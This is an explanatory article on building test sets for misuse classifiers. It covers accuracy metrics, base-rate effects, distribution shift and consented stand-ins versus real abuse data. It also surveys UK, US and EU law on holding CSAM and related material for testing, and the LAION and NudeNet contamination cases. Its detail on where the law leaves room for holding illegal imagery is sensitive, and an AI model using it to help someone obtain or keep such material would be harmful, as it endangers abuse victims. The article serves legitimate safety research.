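# Consented stand-ins versus real harmful data in test sets for misuse classifiers

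## What does a misuse classifier's test set measure, and what can stand in for real abuse?

A misuse classifier is a program that looks for one defined kind of abuse in content or requests. Social platforms run them on uploads and messages to find bullying, grooming of children, deepfakes (recordings in which software has replaced a person's face or voice) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Police forces run them on seized hard drives, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests. The program scores each item and flags it if the score passes a threshold the operator sets. A flag may block the item, send it to a human moderator or trigger a report.

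Testers measure how well a classifier works by running it on a test set, a collection of items they already know to be abusive or harmless. Harmless items are usually easy to find, but abusive ones are often private, rare or illegal to hold. Testers therefore often use stand-ins, which are examples made or chosen to represent real abuse that are not themselves instances of it. The alternative is real material, which is content from actual abuse that was scraped, seized, reported or donated. Whether a good score on stand-ins predicts good performance on real abuse depends first on what the score measures.

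### Hits, misses and false alarms

A classifier can flag an abusive item (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can pass a harmless item (a true negative, TN) or flag it (a false positive, FP). All but one of the usual measures come from the counts of these four outcomes.

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) reports all four counts for a test on real messages. Twenty-six adolescents donated their Instagram archives, and human labellers marked which messages were harassment. A pipeline of two language-model steps then classified 7,525 messages that other people had sent to the donors. Only 40 of these were harassment, of which the pipeline flagged 24 and missed 16. It also flagged 109 harmless messages and passed the other 7,376.

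| Measure | In words | Formula | Instagram test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of abusive items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 24 / 40 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 109 / 7,485 = 1.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are abusive | TP / (TP + FP) | 24 / 133 = 18% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier gets right | (TP + TN) / all items | 7,400 / 7,525 = 98% |
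| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of abusive and of harmless items that the classifier gets right | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 79% |

The 98% accuracy is close to worthless, because a program that flagged nothing would reach 99.5% on the same messages, nearly all of which are harmless. Researchers prefer balanced accuracy when one class is small because it would give that program 50%, the same as random guessing.

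The remaining measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses the scores directly. It is the chance that a random abusive item scores above a random harmless one:

AUC = P(score of abusive item > score of harmless item)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the classifier in use misses a good deal of abuse. For example, in a study commissioned by the software firm ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 machine-generated messages about scams, bullying and gambling. Every harmful English gambling message scored higher than every harmless one, so the AUC for that group was 1.000. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages in that group, because its rule for acting did not follow the gap between the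 harmful and harmless scores.

### What the score is supposed to estimate

Testers use a test set to estimate how a classifier will perform on its target population, the stream of content it will face in use. If the test items are a random sample of that stream, the score differs from the classifier's true performance only by chance, and the likely size of the difference can be calculated. For the Instagram pipeline, this margin is wide. With 40 abusive messages, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of about 45% to 74% (a 95% Wilson interval, the method Tuzhykov also uses). More abusive messages would narrow the interval.

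Adding messages to a test set does not help if they come from a different source than the messages the classifier will face in use. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, use the term external validity for whether performance on a benchmark carries over to other generators, platforms and channels. They also note that a detector may spot the fake voice on a phone call only after the victim has sent the money, a failure that no classification score can capture.

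Distribution shift is a mismatch between test data (or training data) and the target population. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out three basic forms of it. In the notation used here, x is an item, y is its label, p denotes probabilities in the test set, and q denotes probabilities in use.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the right label for any given input stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the textbook example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night. In misuse data, the mix of people writing the messages can change. The service in Tuzhykov's study flagged 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, which Tuzhykov sent without the settings the service offers for such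 reports. With the same classifier and definition of harm, recall would be 95% on a platform where perpetrators wrote all the harmful messages, and about 79% on one where half were bystanders' reports.

In **label shift**, also called prior probability shift, abuse becomes more or less common, q(y) ≠ p(y), but abusive and harmless items each look the same as before, q(x|y) = p(x|y). The usual analogy is a disease that causes the same symptoms whether few or many people in a town have it.

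**Concept shift** is a change in the meaning of the label. The items are the same, q(x) = p(x), but what counts as abuse differs, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) used a Brazilian Federal Police test set that defines abuse imagery as a picture with a child of up to 13 and nudity or sexual activity. A platform that must remove sexual images of anyone under 18 would label a sexual image of a fifteen-year-old differently, and recall on the police set would not measure how well a classifier finds such images. Labels can also be inconsistent within a single project. Pairs of labellers agreed on 97.2% of the Instagram messages, but almost all of that agreement was about harmless ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.112, and a third person had to settle the disputes.

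A tester can repair some of these forms more easily than others. Under pure label shift, recall and the false positive rate carry over, and simple arithmetic corrects the precision. Under covariate shift, the tester needs to know how the inputs differ. Under concept shift, the test has measured a different task. Real cases seldom involve only one form, and a switch from stand-ins to real abuse can easily bring all three. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find assuming covariate shift or label shift alone insufficient for common problems. It adds that without any assumption about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in the new data.

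### Rare abuse and the collapse of precision

Label shift deserves its own numbers, because test sets usually hold far more abuse than real traffic does. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a dataset of phishing websites, gives the formula that links precision to the base rate r, the share of items that are abusive:

precision = (recall × r) / (recall × r + FPR × (1 − r))

On a test set that is half abusive, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99%. If one item in 1,000 is abusive, its precision falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

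Ho and colleagues give the same case in whole numbers. Among 100,000 calls, 100 are attacks. The defence stops 90 of them and interrupts 999 legitimate calls, roughly eleven false alarms for each attack stopped. If one call in 10,000 is an attack, precision drops to 0.9%. AUC is the same at both attack rates, so it is a poor guide to a moderator's workload. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 47% when one call in 1,000 is an attack.

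The distance between test set and traffic can be enormous. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition that Facebook organised, fakes made up 84% of the training clips and half of the test clips. In real traffic, according to Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. At that rate the classifier above would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every fake it caught. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted precision:

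weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

Here α is the number of harmless items per abusive one in real traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. For a balanced test set and traffic with one abusive item in 1,000, α is 999, and the result is the same 8%.

The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. Many test sets contain hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble the abuse, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud. These are useful for finding weaknesses, but Ho and colleagues point out that they can make the false positive rate look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic. A small test set can make the rate look too low. Tuzhykov's service flagged none of the harmless English messages in the payment-fraud set, which would imply a precision of 100% at any base rate. But the set had only 234 English messages, about half of them harmless, so the true false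 positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, and with recall at its lower limit, precision would be 19.5% if 1% of messages were abusive.

Some published results do not include enough information to make the correction. Ernesto and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on the Brazilian police images. Recall of 85% with a false positive rate of 1% would produce roughly that figure, and so would recall of 94% with a false positive rate of 10%. If one image in 1,000 were abusive, precision would be about 8% in the first case and under 1% in the second.

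### Where test examples come from

Test data for misuse classifiers varies in two separate ways: how close it is to real abuse, and who, if anybody, agreed to the use of the material. People in this field tend to treat these as one scale when they sort data into "ethical" stand-ins and "real" data.

| Source | What is real in it | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated items | Only patterns that the generator learned | Often no person is involved |
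| Prompts written by testers | A human's wording, without the intent | The writers |
| Role-play | Live exchanges between people following roles | The players |
| Paid actors | Faces, voices and settings | The actors |
| Proxy tasks | Lawful material of a related kind | Depends on the dataset |
| Adult decoys | The offender's words and intent; the child is invented | The decoy, not the offender |
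| Donated records | The whole exchange | The donor, not necessarily the other party |
| Scraped material | Whatever people posted | Often nobody |
| Seized or reported material | The abuse itself | Not the victims |

Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's messages to one specification, and the messages contain no personal data. Testers wrote the prompts in XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, to catch chatbots that refuse harmless requests. In role-play studies of cyberbullying, teenagers act out a quarrel in a group chat, playing the victim, the bully and supporters of either side. The Deepfake Detection Challenge used paid actors, 3,426 of whom agreed to let researchers film them and manipulate their faces.

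A proxy task is a lawful task, related to the target, that researchers use in place of detecting the abuse itself. For CSAM, the common proxy tasks are age estimation and nudity detection. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses indoor scene recognition, because abuse imagery seldom shows public places.

Conversations with decoys are partly staged and partly real. Volunteers of the American group Perverted-Justice posed as children in chat rooms, where adults approached them with real intent to groom. Researchers later used the logs as examples of grooming.

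Real material can be donated, scraped or seized. Lu and colleagues' study uses donated Instagram archives, and *Unfiltered* (2025) uses a much larger donated collection, with over seven million messages from the accounts of 195 young people. *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (2020) uses posts that researchers scraped from the social network ASKfm, 5,380 of them related to cyberbullying. The Brazilian police set is seized material.

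Test data can be staged without the consent of the people shown, and it can also contain real abuse that was shared with consent. Dolhansky and colleagues compared their dataset with seven earlier deepfake collections and counted no consenting subjects in four of them. Researchers had made those fakes for research, so the clips were staged, but in at least three of the four collections the faces belonged to public figures in YouTube videos. For a fifth collection, DeeperForensics-1.0, researchers filmed 100 people who had agreed and then put their faces onto target videos from the internet. Donated archives contain real abuse and are given with consent, but only from some of the people involved. The Instagram donors and, for minors, their parents could agree to hand over an archive, but they could not consent for the other people whose messages it held. Lu and colleagues removed the donors'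 own messages before the test, so every message in the test was written by someone other than the person who had donated it.

### Training data are not test data

The same kinds of material can also train a classifier, and project descriptions often don't distinguish the two uses. Developers use training data to build the classifier and test data only to measure how well it works. The same classifier can therefore be built with consented data and tested on real abuse, as is often the case.

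Entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge trained on the actors' footage, but half of the hidden test set came from the internet. Lu and colleagues compared their pipeline with an ensemble of 30 classifiers they had trained on public social media posts. On the private messages, the ensemble caught 16 of the 40 cases of harassment and the pipeline caught 24. Some of that lead may be an artefact, because the researchers had refined the pipeline's instructions over dozens of rounds while watching its results on the same labelled messages. A test set that guides development becomes partly training data, so it tends to overstate how well the resulting classifier performs.

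Donated material can be useful for training but not for testing. In the My Pictures Matter campaign, which Monash University announced in *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse*, researchers working with the Australian Federal Police ask consenting adults for photographs of themselves as children. These are real pictures, but they show children in safe situations, so researchers can use them to train a program to recognise a child but not to measure its recall on abuse.

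Some vendors of commercial CSAM classifiers train them directly on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, write that an engineer choosing a tool typically cannot find out which approach a vendor took, let alone how well the tool performs. Knowing the approach would not be enough to judge performance, since even a classifier trained on real images needs to be tested on other real images.

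Academic researchers who work on CSAM usually train models on public data and test them on material seized by police. Ernesto and colleagues also used police images for training. They ran the images through existing models for tasks such as nudity, age and pose, then trained a small final model on the resulting numerical features. The police had designed the set for testing only, so the researchers had to divide it into fixed parts for training, validation and testing. They treat the final model as access-restricted because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from a finished model. Coelho and colleagues note that, because of this risk, the British government forbids training on its Child Abuse Image Database even when police officers handle the data.

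## What does the law let a tester hold?

For most kinds of abuse, the law restricts what people do with the material, not whether they keep it. In most countries, a researcher can hold phishing pages or insulting posts without committing a crime. But possessing CSAM is an offence in itself in most countries, and so is making it. Prosecutors must usually show that the defendant knew about the images, but not that the defendant meant harm. A tester who wants to measure recall on real CSAM therefore needs a specific legal defence, or the help of somebody who has one.

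### Why research is seldom an excuse

Legislators treat each copy of an abuse image as a further injury to the child in it, and both legislators and courts worry that collectors would call themselves researchers. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), an English university lecturer argued that he had kept indecent images of children for academic research. The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but only for a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding such material, and said that courts could treat the claim with some scepticism. In the same year, a US federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Lawrence Matthews, a radio journalist who said he had traded images online to investigate a story.

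Police can run a company's classifier on seized images and return only the scores. Where they are willing to do so, a company with its own collection would struggle to show, under the English test, that it had no alternative.

### Britain's existing defences

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make, show or distribute an indecent photograph of anyone under 18. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess one. Courts count downloading or copying a file as "making" a photograph. A legitimate reason is a defence to possession but not to making, so a tester with a legitimate reason to hold a test set could still commit an offence by backing it up.

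The defences to making are narrower. One covers people who had to make the image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Others cover the intelligence agencies and, since the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator Ofcom. A company might argue that it needed its copies to detect crime, but it would have to prove this as a defendant, and few corporate lawyers would approve a project on that basis.

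Generating the images by machine doesn't avoid the problem, because the 1978 Act also covers "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. Synthetic CSAM used as a test stand-in is as illegal in British law as a photograph.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would clearly cover a tester who retrained an image model to fill gaps in a test set. There are defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. The government had not brought the section into force by August 2026.

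Text can be illegal to possess too. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess an item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. To check whether a filter stops a chatbot from explaining how to groom a child, a tester needs examples of such explanations, which may be illegal to possess. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to this offence.

### The technology testing defence

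These laws also stopped AI companies from checking what their own models could produce. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed. He was explaining a change to the bill that became the 2026 Act. The change extended a clause that had covered only the testing of technology for CSAM to include extreme pornography, intimate images shared or created without consent, and advice on grooming.

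Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Section 112 lists the offences, which include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating a fake intimate image of an adult.

The Act does not limit authorisation to any type of organisation. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* named technology firms and child safety charities as the intended testers. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. The government also planned an expert group to design the safeguards. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025),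 the group's tasks include preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers who might find the work distressing.

Nobody can use the defence yet. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but only as a power to make regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Both Houses must approve any regulations under the affirmative procedure, which the minister described in the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

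Even with regulations in place, the defence would be of limited use to someone testing a classifier. Section 111 covers two purposes: investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and testing whether it can be used to create such material. A classifier does not create material, so holding CSAM to measure a classifier's recall would fall outside the natural meaning of those words. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* likewise describes the power in terms of image generators and their capabilities.

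Authorised testing of image generators offers one partial way to test a classifier on illegal pictures. Many generators have a built-in classifier that blocks abusive outputs, so a tester who tries to get illegal pictures out of the complete system would also learn how often that classifier fails. It is less clear whether the tester could then keep the pictures as a test set for other classifiers. The section covers activities carried out "in connection with" a permitted test, which might include storage. It does not expressly mention retaining information, although the original clause did, according to an explanatory memorandum published by the UK Parliament. Even if the tester could keep the pictures, they would all be machine-made, so a score on them would not establish how a classifier performs on photographs of real abuse.

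This gap will soon matter more. Ofcom finalised rules in November 2026 that would make large platforms look for uncatalogued CSAM in content that users share publicly. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms will probably need classifiers, because matching against known images cannot find new ones. The 2026 Act gives platforms no new way to measure how well those classifiers work on real abuse.

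### Staged images that are illegal because of how they look

A test set made with consenting adults can still be illegal. Under the 1978 Act, a photograph of an adult who merely looks young is not a photograph of a child. But since 6 November 2026, some realistic pornography has been illegal in England and Wales because of what it appears to show, even when every performer is a consenting adult. The new offences come from sections 104, 106 and 107 of the 2026 Act, and IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported their start on that day.

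| What the pornographic image realistically shows | Section | Maximum sentence for possession | Covered by the testing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangulation or suffocation | 104 | 2 years | Yes |
| Penetrative sex between certain relatives, real or pretended | 106 | 2 years | No |
| Sexual activity with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | 107 | 3 years | No |

Publishing any of these images carries up to five years.

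Section 107 bears most directly on stand-ins for CSAM. An image qualifies if a reasonable person looking at it would think that the participants were real and that one of them was under 16 or pretending to be. It must also be explicit and pornographic. In this part of the law, an image is pornographic if it appears to have been produced mainly for sexual arousal, whatever its actual purpose. A convincing imitation of abuse imagery made for a laboratory could therefore easily meet the definition.

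An exception applies where it would be "fanciful" to think the performer was under 16, as with an obviously middle-aged actor in a school uniform, but such an image would be a poor test of a CSAM classifier. The more closely a staged example resembles the abuse, the more useful it is to the tester and the more likely it is to be illegal.

Test sets need labels, but a label such as "girl, 13" might turn an ambiguous picture into an illegal one. The reasonable person judging an image also considers any sound or information associated with it that the holder possesses. No court has yet decided whether a dataset's labels count as such information, but the law's wording is broad enough to include them.

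The performers' consent protects almost nobody except the performers. Under section 107, people who took part in the scene may keep the image and send it to each other if nobody in it was under 16 and the act involved no non-consensual harm. If they send it to a research team, they have "published" it and lose that defence. The researchers and the camera operator don't have the defence because they did not take part.

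For strangulation, section 104 protects participants in a similar way, including those who consented to real strangulation. Section 105, its Scottish counterpart, gives participants the defence only if the act did not actually involve strangling or suffocating anyone. A participant could therefore lawfully keep footage of real, consensual strangulation under section 104 but not under section 105.

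Everyone else must rely on having a "legitimate reason", which is a defence to both possession and publication. Parliament did not define the phrase. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guidance page on the new offences, mentions the defence in one sentence without examples. Testing a classifier under proper controls is a plausible legitimate reason, and signed consent forms would help show good faith. But the holder must prove the defence, and the courts have not yet had time to interpret it. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring a case, which makes a prosecution of careful researchers unlikely.

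The testing power in section 111 would not fill this gap, because the list of offences in section 112 includes the strangulation offence but not those in sections 106 and 107. An AI company's authorised tester who produced a realistic image of an adult pretending to be fifteen would still need a legitimate reason. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

The changes also affect existing datasets. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act and told people to delete any prohibited images before 6 November. Researchers who train or test nudity detectors often use collections of ordinary adult pornography scraped from the web. These could contain scenes of strangulation, so a set that was lawful to hold in October may have become illegal in November. The new offences do not cover staged data such as footage of clothed actors, role-played chats or the face-swapped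 interviews typical of deepfake research.

### The United States

American federal law bans CSAM about as firmly but is more lenient towards consenting adults. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess what the statute calls child pornography. Section 2256 defines the term to include sexually explicit images made with a real person under 18, computer-made images indistinguishable from these, and images altered to show an identifiable child.

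The law has no exception for research. The main defence to a possession charge applies to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This protects somebody who comes across an image by accident. It cannot support a test set, because two images are too few to measure recall usefully.

Online platforms that become aware of apparent CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that runs the national reporting line, and preserve the reported content for a year. Since 2024 they may keep it longer to reduce online child exploitation, and they have limited protection from lawsuits and prosecution over this work. Unlike a start-up or a university, a large platform therefore lawfully holds real material from its own traffic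 and has at least an argument for testing its classifier on that material.

NCMEC cannot remove this difference, because it may give platforms hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, but not the images themselves. A platform can use hashes to find copies of a known image, but not to test whether a classifier would recognise a new one.

#### Youthful adults and virtual children

In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government may ban real CSAM because making it harms a child, but the 1996 ban also covered films with youthful-looking adults and computer images of children who did not exist. The Court held that producing these harmed no child and that the government could not ban them simply because they might encourage abusers.

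In 2003, Congress replaced the ban with a narrower law that covers computer images indistinguishable from real ones, but defendants can escape conviction by proving that everyone shown was an adult. A staged example with consenting adult performers is therefore usually lawful in the United States if it is not obscene, but the same file could lead to prosecution in England. A research team with members in both countries will in practice have to follow the stricter law when sharing files.

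Congress also made it a crime to produce, distribute or possess obscene images of minors engaged in sexual acts, whether or not the minors exist. The possession part of that law has since come into question. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic pictures of young children in sexual poses and with sending such material to a minor. The government conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child.

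In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge on 25 August (Lee, 2026). The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It made an exception in 1990 for CSAM that shows real children, but after *Free Speech Coalition* that exception did not extend to virtual children. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Lee expressed concern about applying these old distinctions to modern image generators but held that only the Supreme Court could change them.

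The ruling will do little to help testers. It concerns private possession at home, and the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. The decision would not protect a company that generated synthetic CSAM in its office and passed it to an outside evaluator. Forensic specialists in Britain should not rely on it either. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that the ruling rests on constitutional protections with no real counterpart in the United Kingdom.

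#### The case for a federal safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued for legal protection for companies that test whether their models can produce CSAM. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers behave like hostile users and try to defeat a model's safeguards. If they succeed, they may have created an illegal image. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers in that position. Pfefferkorn argues that because tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, the government should encourage those companies to make the models as safe as possible.

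If the law made an exception for testing, an offender could claim to be red teaming. Requiring advance approval, as Britain plans to do, would largely prevent this, because an offender could not invent the excuse after an arrest. But it would also exclude independent researchers who lack the money or connections to get approval. Arkansas has an exception for testing in its state law, but a state cannot waive a federal offence, so a tester there would still risk federal prosecution.

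Two bills in Congress address related problems. One, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, concerns AI companies that train models on huge collections of web data without screening the data for CSAM. Cornyn presented it as a way to find such material before it reaches a model. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*, the bill would give legal protection to companies that followed its guidelines in good faith, and would fund research on automated detection. This is closer to classifier testing than a red-teaming safe harbour would be, since companies need a detector to screen their data. But protecting a company that finds and removes CSAM does not permit it to keep the images for testing.

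The other is the U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which would limit the liability of cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) records that the bill moved from the Senate to the House on 21 May 2026. Approved vendors would have to meet security requirements and have a contract with a police force or prosecutor. The bill could make it easier for police to store large collections outside their own buildings, but it would not give developers a right to test on them.

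### The European Union

EU law leaves more to national governments. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish the production, distribution and possession of CSAM when done "without right". According to the preamble, this phrase allows countries to create defences for scientific and similar purposes, and for authorities investigating crime. A tester's position therefore depends on whether the country has such a defence and how its courts interpret it. A project that moves a test set between member states needs to check the law in both.

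The directive also covers sexual images of people who only appear to be children, but member states may exempt images of people who were in fact adults. The problem that consenting adult performers pose under English law can therefore arise in some EU countries but not others. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revision that explicitly addresses AI-generated material, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2025.

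For other kinds of abuse, data protection law is often the greater obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing information about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Grooming and harassment messages contain a lot of such information. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must come from the person the information is about. A study of donated messages like Lu and colleagues' would therefore probably have to rely on the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as removing names. Private organisations also need legal authorisation to process data about people's criminal offences, and a label identifying a named sender as a groomer could fall under that rule.

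Consent from actors is simpler, but they can withdraw it under the GDPR. A test set that loses some of its actors may no longer give scores comparable with earlier ones.

### Terrorist content and intimate images

British terrorism law makes clearer allowance for researchers than CSAM law does. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and Parliament amended the Act in 2019 to state that academic research and journalism can qualify. A university group could therefore hold bomb-making manuals to test a chatbot's filter with much more confidence than it could hold abuse images. A company's in-house testers would have to argue that their work also qualifies.

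Intimate images of adults differ again, because the offence usually depends on consent. In Britain it is a crime to share an intimate photograph of an adult without consent, or to create a fake one. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish such images, real or fake, without consent. Neither offence covers mere possession. The performers' agreement therefore matters far more here than under section 107. If an adult agrees to pose for an intimate photograph and to let researchers share it, sharing it is generally lawful. But consent usually can't be seen in an image, so a classifier given only the pixels has no basis for telling a picture its subject shared willingly from one a former partner leaked.

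### When public datasets turn out to contain CSAM

Testers can break these laws without intending to hold abuse material. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is a list of nearly six billion web links with captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to CSAM.

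Thiel found this out without building a collection of the images. Thiel picked out suspicious links using the scores LAION had already given its entries for unsafe content, then had software compare the linked pictures with hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with authority to examine such material, helped confirm the matches. The search found more than 3,200 suspected cases, of which outside bodies confirmed about 1,000. The true number was probably higher, because hash matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued, and many links had gone dead.

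LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links, but it could not recall the pictures that other people had already downloaded. Under British law, people have a defence to possessing an image if they have not seen it and have no cause to suspect what it is. American prosecutors must prove that the defendant possessed it knowingly. Both protections became weaker for anyone who had read about Thiel's findings and kept an unfiltered copy.

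A second case involved NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build and test nudity detectors. It had been available for download since 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it contained more than 120 images of identified or known victims of child sexual abuse. The centre found over 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model that came with them.

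Researchers choose proxy tasks such as nudity detection to stay within the law. One developer, Mark Russo, downloaded the NudeNet dataset to test a nudity detector and put the files on Google Drive. Google detected abuse images among them and suspended his account.

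## Why would a classifier score differently on stand-ins and on real abuse?

Most testers cannot lawfully hold the worst material, so they need to know how far a score on stand-ins is likely to be off, and in which direction. Several causes can create a distribution shift between a test set and real traffic, and some raise the score while others lower it. Much of the best evidence comes from network security and speech research, where people have been able to compare simulated and real data directly.

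### Traces of how the set was made

A classifier will use anything that separates the two classes in its data. If the abusive examples come from one production process and the harmless ones from another, traces of those processes (production artefacts) may be easier to detect than the abuse.

An early case involved intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested a range of them for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and launched attacks inside the simulation. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms at the same rate on this traffic as on real traffic.

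Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much this mattered by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It recorded the values of one byte in packets that opened a connection during a week without attacks, then raised an alarm at any new value. The best version, which read the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, their detector caught none.

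Another giveaway was a counter in each packet that goes down by one at every router. It was one lower in many attack packets than in ordinary packets. Mahoney and Chan believed this was because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different machines.

One group of researchers proposed keeping the simulated attacks but adding real background traffic. On the mixed data, one of their detectors caught 30 attacks instead of 87, but the share of its detections made for a reason connected to how the attack worked rose from 56% to 83%. Lincoln Laboratory had meanwhile built a new testbed, LARIAT. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann presented it in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* as a simpler way to develop and evaluate detectors. Researchers still went on using the old data for lack of anything better, according to a critique published by KDnuggets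 (2007).

Detectors of fake speech have had the same problem. ASVspoof is a series of competitions for programs that tell synthetic or converted voices from genuine ones. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that genuine recordings in the 2019 data tended to have longer silences at the start and end than the fakes did, because speech generators usually produce no such silence. They trained a small network only on the length of the opening silence, and it had an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings, and guessing would give 50%. A much stronger detector's equal error rate rose from 7.35% on the original test clips to 35.32% after the researchers trimmed the silences.

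Silence can be a legitimate clue, since its faint background noise is hard to fake, but its length is unreliable because a forger can change it with any audio editor. For the 2021 competition, the organisers included a hidden subset of clips without silences. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the ten best systems did substantially worse on it, especially against text-to-speech fakes. But the hidden subset did not count towards the rankings, and the rest of the 2021 data still had the flaw. Müller and colleagues' one-number network reached error rates of 17% to 20% on the portion they could test. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes how the next edition also changed the source recordings, from about 100 speakers in an echo-free chamber to more than 4,000 speakers recorded outside studios.

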